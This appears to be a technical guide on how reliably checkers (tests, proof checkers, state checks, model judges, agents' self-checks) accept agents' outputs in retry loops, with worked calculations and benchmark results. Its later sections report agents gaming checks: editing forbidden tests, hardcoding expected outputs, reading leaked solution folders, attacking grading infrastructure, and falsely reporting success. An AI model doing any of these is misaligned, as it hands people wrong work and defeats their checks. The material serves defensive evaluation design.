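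This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' report of a higher "false positive rate" for weaker models, because their rate is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar's is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. A weak model writes so many wrong programs that the tests accept many of them even when f is small. With t = 1, a model with p = 0.1 and f = 2% has a precision of 85%, while one with p = 0.85 and f = 30% has a precision of 95%.

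The likely reason f rises is that strong models make subtler mistakes. A weak model's wrong program often fails on ordinary inputs, so almost any test would catch it. A strong model's wrong program handles those inputs but fails on an unusual one that nobody wrote a test for.

The result extends beyond unit tests. Zhou and colleagues had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve problems from 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, and grade one another's solutions. The graders missed strong models' errors much more often than weak models' errors. Filtering can therefore help a weaker model catch up with a moderately stronger one. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, the accuracy gap between them shrank by 75.7%.

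If a checker gives a score, a developer can correct part of the problem by setting a separate passing score for each model whose answers it checks. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) scored wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, no more than expected by chance. The larger model's answers had been getting higher scores whether they were right or wrong. A test suite that only passes or fails has no passing score to adjust. With either kind of checker, a developer who changes the agent's model needs to measure f again.

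### Choosing the number of attempts and the strictness together

SPLIT is Iyengar's method for dividing a budget between attempts, models and checks. It starts from a pilot in which the developer knows which outputs are right and which ones the checker accepted. SPLIT uses the pilot to estimate how p, t and f vary across tasks, predicts the result of each way of dividing the budget, and picks the best.

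Iyengar tested SPLIT on public data from seven benchmarks, fitting it on half of the tasks and scoring its choices on the rest. Its choices fell 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points short of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting. For instance, always using the strongest model fell about 12 points short on a set of mathematics problems, because small budgets did not cover even one of its attempts. But on competitive programming with real tests, SPLIT's advantage over always using the strongest model was not statistically significant.

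The most relevant result for agents is about how strict the checker should be. Iyengar used 22 recorded runs of a coding agent on each of 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with a language model estimating the probability that each patch was correct. With only one run per issue, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. SPLIT used no checker for one run, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one from four runs on. Returning the highest-scoring patch did better than any of the three fixed thresholds tested, and with sixteen runs it beat the best of them by 4.4 points.

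SPLIT counts a wrong output and no output as equally bad, so its choices will be too lenient for a developer who would much rather have no patch than a wrong one. The penalty calculations above are the better guide in that case.

### Checking one output several times

A developer can also use the budget to check the same output again, which *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes from drawing new outputs. Suppose a noisy checker accepts a particular wrong output with probability 1/4 and a particular right one with probability 3/4, and that its verdicts are independent. The effect of three checks depends on how the developer combines the verdicts.

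| Rule | Accepts the wrong output | Accepts the right output |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 25% | 75% |
| Two of three checks accept | 16% | 84% |
| All three checks accept | 2% | 42% |
| At least one of three checks accepts | 58% | 98% |

Lu proves that a majority vote over enough independent checks can make errors as rare as desired if the checker accepts each wrong output at most a third of the time and each right output at least two thirds of the time.

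The last row of the table applies to resampling. If an agent cannot solve a task, three attempts produce three wrong outputs, and with an f of 1/4 the checker has a 58% chance of accepting one of them. Rerunning an unreliable test suite until it passes also raises the chance of accepting a wrong output, even when there is only one output to test.

Lu's theorem does not cover correlated verdicts, and repeated verdicts from a language model are usually correlated. If the model misses an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge, it will probably miss the error next time too, and so may other models with similar training. Iyengar examined eight language-model judges on 500 mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

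In these conditions, a larger panel can accept more wrong answers. Suppose a randomly chosen judge has a 75% chance of accepting each answer in one group, which makes up 60% of wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting each of the rest. One judge accepts 47% of wrong answers. A very large panel deciding by majority accepts nearly all of the first group and almost none of the rest, so its f is about 60%. If 90% of right answers pass every judge and the others pass none, one judge and the panel both accept 90% of right answers. With p = 0.4, precision falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel.

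A panel of judges lowers precision when it increases false acceptances by a larger proportion than true ones. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly drawn judge. On the mathematics problems, the panel raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right ones. The first increase is proportionally larger, and precision fell on 61% of the problems. The eight extra verdicts hardly changed the final success rate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same panel accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidate answers per question and by 4.8 with 64.

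Requiring every check to accept is stricter than a majority vote but has a similar weakness. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates what happens when half of the outputs are right and the checker accepts all right outputs and, on average, 30% of wrong ones. The table compares independent verdicts with verdicts that have a correlation of 0.3 on the same wrong output.

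| Checks that must all accept | Precision, independent | Precision, correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

With five checks, the share of wrong outputs among those returned is about twenty times higher than it would be if the checks were independent. The wrong outputs that pass four checks are mostly ones the checker is prone to accept, so a fifth check catches few of them.

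If the checker accepts some wrong outputs every time, precision has a ceiling that more checks cannot raise. When 10% of wrong outputs pass every time, the ceiling is 91% if half of all outputs are right and 53% if only a tenth are. Extra checks can even lower precision if the checker reliably accepts few of the right outputs. In one of Han's examples, a single check accepts right outputs more than twice as often as wrong ones, yet with enough checks, nearly every output that passes them all is wrong.

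These results come from calculations and simulations, but Han also cites measurements of how large blind spots can be. Kohli found that nine leading models from seven families, acting as judges, together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Tsui found that 14 open models, when checking their own work, missed 64.5% of the errors they caught when someone else presented them.

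Repeating a check can still help when the verdict varies between calls on the same output, because averaging the verdicts evens out that noise. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that combining repeated evaluation, finer scores and separate criteria improved selection among agent runs. Checking each output in a sample of wrong outputs twice is enough to estimate how correlated the checker's mistakes are. If the correlation is high, Han recommends spending the money on a different kind of check, such as a model from another family, a tool that runs the code or an outside source of facts.

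## Choosing a checker and measuring its errors

The calculations above take t and f as given, but both depend on the kind of checker, and each kind misses different errors. When an agent merges duplicate customer records in a database, for example, any of these checkers could accept a wrong result.

| Checker | How it could accept a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement requires that no duplicates remain, but not that every customer does. An empty table satisfies it. |
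| Tests | The agent's program fails on names with accents, and none of the test records has one. |
| Check of the final state | The database has no duplicates now, but a nightly import will bring them back. |
| Model judge | The agent's report is convincing, and the judge overlooks 12 missing customers out of 40,000. |
| The agent's own check | The agent looks for leftover duplicates with the same faulty matching rule it used to merge them. |

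### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it. It almost never accepts an invalid proof, so f is close to zero if the checker is judged only on whether the proof establishes the statement. But the statement itself may not match what the developer meant, and the checker doesn't test for that.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) applied proof checking to all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, they produced a formal specification of what the code must do and a proof that a correct fix satisfies it. One issue concerned plots whose edges were cut off. Its specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's bounding box and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a proof checker would accept any box big enough to contain the points, however much empty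 space it left.

Agents often leave gaps like this. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications, 56% passed an audit, and most of the others failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour. Writing them did not help the model resolve more issues. When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification, the share of issues resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. A proof checker is therefore most useful in a retry loop when the statement to be proved comes from a source more reliable than the agent.

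Developers can test a specification in some of the ways Ma and colleagues did. It should reject the original buggy code and most versions of the correct fix with one operator changed. Language models can also audit the specification by trying to write wrong code that satisfies it. These tests find gaps, but nothing can prove that a specification matches an intention stated in ordinary language. In a large repository, a proof that the fix meets the specification also relies on assumptions about the existing functions the fix calls, and it covers a version of the fix rewritten for the proof checker rather than the code that will run.

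### Tests

A passing test shows that the program gave the expected result on one input in one environment. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 sources on what such results can establish. A reproduction test fails on the buggy code and passes on a correct fix, so passing it shows that the bug no longer occurs in the case tested. Passing a regression test shows that some other behaviour still works. Coverage figures show which lines the tests ran, but a test can run a line without checking its result.

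The software that runs the tests can also cause errors. In one early experiment on repairing PHP, the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed. A skipped test can look like a pass, so a developer should record each test's result, not only the final exit status.

Several audits have measured how often the tests in SWE-bench Verified accept wrong patches. The agents could not see these tests, so the errors come from gaps in the tests rather than from agents gaming them.

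SWE-bench checks a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on passing patches from three agents, and 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and found different behaviour in 29.6%. A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be right, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. One wrong patch was supposed to stop a mathematics library from reporting imaginary coordinates when there were none. It turned the check off in the affected mode, so the library also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

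In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write subtly wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents and lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. On one Django issue, 25 wrong patches had passed because the original tests used only text passwords, while a correct fix also had to handle numbers. Ma and colleagues found counterexamples to about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches.

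These percentages are shares of accepted patches, or one minus precision. The corresponding values of f are higher. The 30 agents attempted 500 issues each, giving 15,000 results. If the 8,857 patches that passed both the old and the new tests were right and all the other results were wrong, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong results, an f of 36%. The same calculation with Wang's 11% gives an f of roughly 13% for three older agents, partly because Wang and colleagues counted only patches they were certain about. Both figures are rough, but they are well above the 5% in the earlier examples, and they come from established projects with extensive tests.

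### Tests that reject right answers

Making tests stricter lowers f but can also lower t. The new tests that Yu and colleagues generated were too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks because they required details specific to the developers' own fix. The researchers had to correct those tests by hand.

The original tests have the same fault, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI took 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that the problem did not require, and in 18.8%, they tested for features that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names, so a correct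 patch that uses any other name fails.

The 138 tasks were not a random sample, since tasks with faulty tests are among those a good model is most likely to fail. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed, more than the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken as well. Its reviewers found that many tests were too strict. On 9.4% of tasks, though, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

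A task whose tests reject every reasonable solution is especially harmful in a retry loop. The agent either uses all its attempts or produces an output that passes but is probably wrong or a lucky guess. When every attempt at a task fails, a developer should read the tests before allowing more attempts.

### Passing tests and being acceptable

The evaluation group METR (2026) asked whether project maintainers would accept patches that pass automatic tests. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents whose models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

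That estimate adjusts for how strict the maintainers were. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Without the adjustment, the agents would look even worse.

The maintainers rejected some passing patches because they broke other code or failed to fix the issue, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to measure. The result therefore does not mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. A developer who wants patches that maintainers will merge needs more than tests, and should count a badly written patch as wrong when measuring f.

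### Checks of the final state

A checker can read the files, settings and database records that an agent leaves behind when it works in ordinary applications. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) used AI to generate such checkers for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. These checkers agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 completed runs, while a model judge that read the agent's actions and looked at screenshots agreed on 95. Some errors, such as typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, barely show in a screenshot but are obvious in the file.

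The generated checkers needed debugging first. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared each checker's verdict with that of a language model that examined the run. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checker was wrong on 76 of them. An automatic procedure fixed 68 of these errors, 47 in its first round. On the 120 runs judged by humans, agreement with the human judgments rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

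About one run in six therefore exposed an error in a checker that had already passed its own tests. There may have been more errors, because this comparison cannot detect mistakes that the checker and the model share. The 94.1% agreement rate also does not separate false acceptances from false rejections, so it gives neither f nor t.

This kind of checker cannot evaluate anything the application does not record. For example, it may detect both boxes and the arrow in a diagram file but cannot determine whether the arrow appears to connect the boxes. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks from the benchmark for such reasons, so their agreement figures apply only to tasks that suit state checks.

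The time of the check matters as well. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, gave agents 20 tasks that involved repairing a running system, such as a messaging service that had become slow. Their checker has two parts:

- The *outcome gate* keeps sending traffic for three minutes after the agent has stopped, and measures errors, speed and the share of requests that succeed.
- The *safety gate* restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then confirms that the repair is still in place, that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what it was allowed to change.

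In 782 of the failed runs, the agent's change was in place when the agent declared success but did not survive a restart or the fault's next trigger. A single check at that moment could have missed these failures.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether an agent's report could get a failed repair accepted. They modified one task so that an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. They then set the diagnosis check to accept any report that the fault was resolved. The agent falsely reported success in 11 of 17 runs and reported failure in the other 6. The outcome checks rejected all 11 false reports. On the unmodified task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

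The false reports were honest mistakes. Before each one, the agent ran a check that was sound but too short. It wrote a test record to the database, and the write succeeded just before the fault returned.

Eleven cases are too few to establish a low f. If the checker accepted 20% of such failures, it would still reject eleven in a row about 9% of the time. The cases also come from one task and one kind of failure. The experiment does establish that the outcome checks worked independently of the agent's report.

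Fu and colleagues use two tests that work for almost any checker. For every task, they confirm that a scripted correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails. The tests take two runs per task and reveal whether a checker accepts or rejects everything.

### Model judges

A language model can judge qualities that are hard to measure with a program, such as the layout of a diagram or the tone of a letter, but some models are much stricter than others. Fu and colleagues asked four models whether the agents in their experiment had tried to cheat. Of the 2,272 runs that all four scored, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0% as suspicious or worse and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3%.

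Some of this disagreement is about where to set the boundaries between categories. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra put only 51% of the runs in the same category, but they ranked the runs similarly by suspicion (rank correlation 0.85). A developer who uses a judge's score can therefore choose the passing score from a hand-checked sample instead of relying on the judge's own categories. Judges may also refuse to score a run, as Claude Opus 5.5 did for 696 of the 3,000, and a loop must not treat a refusal as an acceptance.

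When a program can do the check, it is usually the better choice. The *OpenComputer* comparison suggests this, and so does InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, which compared six ways of making a language model's output more reliable. In the InfoQ test, deterministic checks beat paid models, while voting and self-correction held back doubtful records but did not recover accuracy.

### The agent's own checks

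Most agents check their work before they finish, and that check could be used to decide when to stop retrying. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable it is. They ran ten agents three times on each of the 89 command-line tasks in TerminalBench 2.1. For each run, they took the agent's first complete solution, rebuilt it in a clean environment and scored it with the benchmark's official tests. They then compared the agent's own verdict with the test result.

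The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions. The table gives the results for three of them and the average of all ten.

| Agent | Wrong solutions detected | Right solutions passed | Passed solutions that were right | Detected errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.8% | 92.6% | 29.8% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.9% | 91.5% | 55.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.6% | 91.5% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
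| Average of ten | 61.4% | 90.3% | 51.5% | 49.4% |

On average, the agents failed to detect 38.6% of their wrong solutions and raised a false alarm, or got no usable result, on 9.7% of the right ones. As a checker, the average agent therefore has a t of about 90% and an f of about 38%. Since 31.9% of the first complete solutions were right, the precision formula predicts that 52% of the passing solutions would be right. Luo and colleagues measured 51.5%.

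The stronger agents were worse at finding their own errors. The four with the most accurate first solutions detected between 49% and 58% of their wrong solutions, while the other six detected between 63% and 72%. This fits Iyengar's finding that tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when a stronger model wrote them. However, the stronger agents were much better at repair. GPT-5.5 repaired three quarters of the errors it detected, and Qwen3.5-9B repaired less than a quarter.

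An agent's report of an error deserves more trust than its report of success. When the agents' checks indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. Continuing to work after their first complete solution raised the agents' average accuracy from 31.9% to 57.3%. It makes sense to let an agent check and repair its work within an attempt, but a separate checker should decide whether to accept the result.

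These rates come from a single scaffold, and language models found the first complete solution and classified the agent's checks. On 20 runs that people had also labelled, the three models were right 77% to 87% of the time. The rates could be off by several points, but hardly by enough to make the agents' own approval reliable.

### Measuring f and t on a sample

Published error rates can guide the choice of checker, but f and t also depend on the agent and the tasks. A developer can measure them by having people examine some of the outputs from the pilot:

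1. Decide what counts as a right output, including whether style and side effects matter.
2. Run the checker on all the outputs, then draw one random sample from those it accepted and another from those it rejected.
3. Mix the two samples and hide the checker's verdicts from the reviewers. Add some outputs already known to be good, as METR did, to see how strict the reviewers are.
4. Have the reviewers label each output right, wrong or uncertain, and give evidence such as an input on which it fails.
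5. Scale the results up to the full set of outputs.

The rejected outputs are necessary because accepted ones alone give only precision, which changes with p.

Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks. The checker accepts 400 outputs and rejects 600, and reviewers examine 100 from each group.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the sample of 100 | 90 | 5 |
| Wrong in the sample of 100 | 10 | 95 |
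| Estimated right in the whole group | 360 | 30 |
| Estimated wrong in the whole group | 40 | 570 |

The checker accepted an estimated 40 of 610 wrong outputs, so f is 6.6%. It accepted 360 of 390 right ones, so t is 92%. Skipping the last step of the procedure would give an f of 10/105, or 9.5%, because the sample contains too many accepted outputs.

Samples of this size give imprecise estimates. With 10 wrong outputs among 100 accepted ones, the 95% interval for the true share of wrong outputs is 4.9% to 17.6%, which puts f between about 3% and 11%. If the agent later works on harder tasks with p = 0.1, and t and f stay the same, precision could be anywhere from 48% to 76%. Most of the uncertainty in f comes from the accepted outputs, so examining more of those narrows it fastest. It is worth sampling outputs accepted on late attempts separately, because a larger share of them is likely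 to be wrong.

A checker that accepts no wrong outputs in a small sample may still accept some in use. If it rejects every one of n randomly sampled wrong outputs, the 95% upper limit on f is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With 60 wrong outputs the limit is 4.9%, and getting it below 1% takes 299. These limits assume that the outputs come from different tasks, and 60 wrong outputs from six tasks would be much weaker evidence.

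Deliberately broken outputs are an easy way to find faults in a checker, but they can give a poor estimate of f because an agent's real mistakes may be harder to detect. The sample for estimating f should come from the agent that the loop will use.

Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the uncertain labels instead of forcing a decision. A developer can then calculate f twice, counting the uncertain outputs first as right and then as wrong. If the two values of f lead to different limits on attempts, those outputs need to be examined more closely.

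Errors that reviewers find can become new tests, but the improved checker then needs testing on a fresh sample, because it will do well on the outputs used to improve it. Wu and colleagues also separate the checks that guide a repair from those that measure the final result. In a retry loop, this means holding back some tests and hiding their content and results from the agent until the loop has chosen an output.

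Because f can rise with a stronger model, it needs to be measured again after an upgrade. With t at 95% and f at 5%, raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise precision from 89% to 95%. If f also rose to 20%, precision would instead fall to 83%. A new prompt, scaffold or type of task can also change f, and a rise in the share of outputs accepted would not show that f had changed.

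## When agents pass the check without doing the task

Most of the false acceptances discussed so far were accidents, in which an agent tried to do the task, got it wrong, and the checker missed the mistake. An agent can also try to pass the check instead of doing the task. If a developer asks for a program that converts dates, the agent might read the tests and write a program that only returns the stored answers they expect. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and a particular way of doing it an *exploit*.

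Retrying makes both problems worse because the loop keeps only attempts that pass. On a task the agent can't do, it will eventually return either an exploit or a lucky guess, which can pass without any intent to cheat.

Better tests reduce accidental passes, and protecting the checker reduces exploits. But as long as any wrong output can pass, retrying until the checker accepts still selects for such outputs. The only ways to limit this selection are to make fewer attempts or to add a check that the loop does not use to decide when to stop.

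### How retrying selects exploits

Suppose an attempt solves the task with probability p and exploits the check with probability h, and the checker accepts both kinds of output and rejects everything else. Exploits then make up h/(p + h) of the accepted outputs. As with precision, this share doesn't depend on the number of attempts. If h is 0.02, the share is 4% when p is 0.5, 17% when p is 0.1, and 50% when p is 0.02.

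If an agent cannot solve a task, any output the checker accepts is an exploit. If each attempt independently has probability h of producing an exploit that passes, the chance of accepting one within k attempts is 1 − (1 − h)^k. With h = 0.02 and 50 attempts, that chance is 64%.

The table shows results for an agent that has p = 0.5 on half of its tasks and cannot solve the other half, with h = 0.02 on every task.

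| Attempts allowed | Tasks ending with a right output | Tasks ending with an exploit | Exploits among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| 3 | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 48% | 11% | 19% |
| 50 | 48% | 34% | 41% |

Raising the limit from ten attempts to fifty adds almost no right outputs and triples the number of exploits.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) measures cheating with the same ratio, the share of confirmed cheats among solutions that pass the visible tests. Dividing by all solutions would make a model that fails every test look honest. The ratio is the right measure of how far to trust a loop's output, but a poor way to compare two agents' tendency to cheat, because if both have the same h, the one that solves more tasks will have the lower ratio.

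Selecting the version with the best test score can also discard a genuine solution. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build whole programs, including a C compiler, while a search procedure scored each version on tests the agent could see. In one run, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. It also wrote a version that only stored the expected results of the visible tests. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it because of its higher visible score.

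### How often agents exploit tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating with tasks that agents could not pass honestly. They altered the tests for 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 103 shorter LiveCodeBench problems to contradict the written specification. One version changed a single expected value, and the other added a test requiring a second, incompatible result. They told agents to follow the specification and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so they counted any pass as cheating.

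GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed value. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs or interfered with how the tests compared results. Passing a faulty test does not prove that the agent meant to cheat. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.1 justified matching one as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task.

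Letting agents submit up to ten times in a run, and telling them after each failure which tests they had failed, raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% with a single submission to 38%. It also raised the average success rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents become more inclined to cheat after honest solutions fail. The comparison does not separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra submissions.

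Resampling gives the agent no feedback, but accepting the first run that passes can still produce more false passes than feedback did here. If each fresh run had a 33% chance of cheating on every conflicting task, two runs would produce a false pass on 55% of them. The true figure would be lower if agents cheat much more often on some tasks than on others.

More rounds of work did not reliably help in *SpecBench* either. Its visible tests cover each feature separately, while its hidden tests combine features that the specification requires to work together. Nearly all agents came close to passing every visible test, but the gap between visible and hidden results persisted over further rounds, and in the worst runs it often grew. Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad a label for the distinction drawn here. When they inspected the programs, they rarely found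 deliberate exploits. Far more often, the agent had built features that worked alone but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

This also explains why stronger models did better in *SpecBench* but generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*. Building a program whose parts work together takes skill, and so does finding a way to pass an impossible test.

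### What current models do

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four newer models on *ImpossibleBench*: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, another reward-hacking benchmark, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time. A measured cheating rate therefore applies to a particular kind of shortcut, not to the model in general.

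Their own benchmark tests a third kind. They gave each of 89 command-line tasks a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and logged every access to those files. They then varied the agent's instructions.

| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
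| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic condition, because a developer who knew about a leak would close it. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models but did not work for Gemini. The figures in the first column are harder to interpret, because the instructions did not mention the folder. The only sign that agents should not explore it was a note inside, and an agent could open the other files without reading that note. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. Agents may also have used other shortcuts, which would not appear in the log because it records only the planted one.

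Warnings have backfired elsewhere too. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an instruction not to hack raised the older Claude Opus 4.6's hacking rate on impossible tasks in graphical applications from 24.0% to 31.6%. On impossible coding problems, however, the same kind of instruction cut Claude Mythos Preview's rate from 37.5% to 20.0%.

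Roth and colleagues found more cheating on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The results probably differ because the shortcuts take different amounts of effort. Opening a folder is equally easy on any task, and the agent has more time and more reason to do it on a hard one. But to pass contradictory tests in a large repository, the agent still has to understand the code.

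Some recent models cheat much less on particular tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with very hard, sometimes impossible, hacking challenges, where part of the surrounding infrastructure offered an easier but unauthorised way to get a result. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had trained Astra against cheating on other tasks but not on this kind of trap. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services, so Astra's result is limited evidence of how it would behave on other work.

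### Choosing the highest-scoring output

Some loops make a fixed number of attempts and return the highest-scoring one. If an exploit can earn a very high score, extra attempts can cause these loops to return fewer correct outputs.

Suppose 30% of outputs are correct and score 0.9, 69% are wrong and score 0.5, and 1% are exploits that score 1.0. The loop returns a correct output only if at least one of the n outputs is correct and none is an exploit. The probability of this is 0.99^n − 0.69^n.

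| Outputs scored | Chance of returning a right one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |

With a limit of twenty attempts, a loop that instead returned the first output to score at least 0.9 would be right on 97% of tasks, and raising the limit would not lower that figure. In this example, right outputs can't be distinguished by their scores, so choosing the highest score only makes the loop more likely to return an exploit. When scores separate good outputs from mediocre ones and exploits are rare, choosing the highest score can work better, as it did in Iyengar's test with up to sixteen runs of a coding agent.

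Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in 2022, calling it *overoptimisation*, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) credits Gao among those who observed it when choosing the best of n responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) says that quality usually rises and then falls as n grows. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this happens because a larger n makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the scorer's errors.

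*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that the problem must appear when n is large, and examines a rule between choosing a response at random and always taking the highest-scoring one. *From Curiosity to Caution* makes the selection more pessimistic without retraining the scorer. Combining several scorers also reduces the problem but does not remove it. These remedies apply to single responses, so a developer would need to test them on agent runs before relying on them.

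The simplest precaution is to choose n from a pilot in which people have judged the outputs. The score cannot show when quality begins to fall, because the highest score keeps rising after that point. Particular care may be needed when the scorer is a language model. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, although this is a commentator's impression and not a measurement.

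### Protecting the checker and hiding tests

A loop should run its checker where the agent cannot change it, on a fresh copy of the output with the original tests restored. Zhong and colleagues tried making the tests read-only and undoing any edits before scoring. These measures preserved performance on ordinary tasks and worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. They did not stop agents from writing code tailored to the tests. The precaution requires little beyond the initial engineering, so it makes sense even though it is incomplete.

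The separation can have flaws. In an earlier version of one *Incident-Arena* task, an agent ran its own commands on the grading machine. Fu and colleagues now use a model judge to distinguish suspicious behaviour, clear exploits, and exploits that also pass the check. Tracking all three can help a developer notice a weakness before an agent successfully exploits it.

Detecting these exploits requires more than reviewing the final answer. *BenchShield* (2026) studied 314 runs containing exploits and found that agents did legitimate work before exploiting the check. It recommends inspecting the environment for weaknesses beforehand and recording what the agent does during the run. Models can monitor such records, but in *ImpossibleBench* they caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating in large repositories, compared with 86% to 89% on short problems.

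Hiding the tests had a much larger effect, cutting cheating in *ImpossibleBench* to nearly zero. But agents also succeeded less often on the ordinary tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to learn what the code had to do. A compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide others, and hidden tests would have exposed the fake compiler immediately.

Showing the agent more tests is not a reliable substitute for hidden tests. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden results shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Hidden tests also take work to write, and *SpecBench* has an average of 93 per task, compared with 59 visible ones.

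### Keeping a second check for the end

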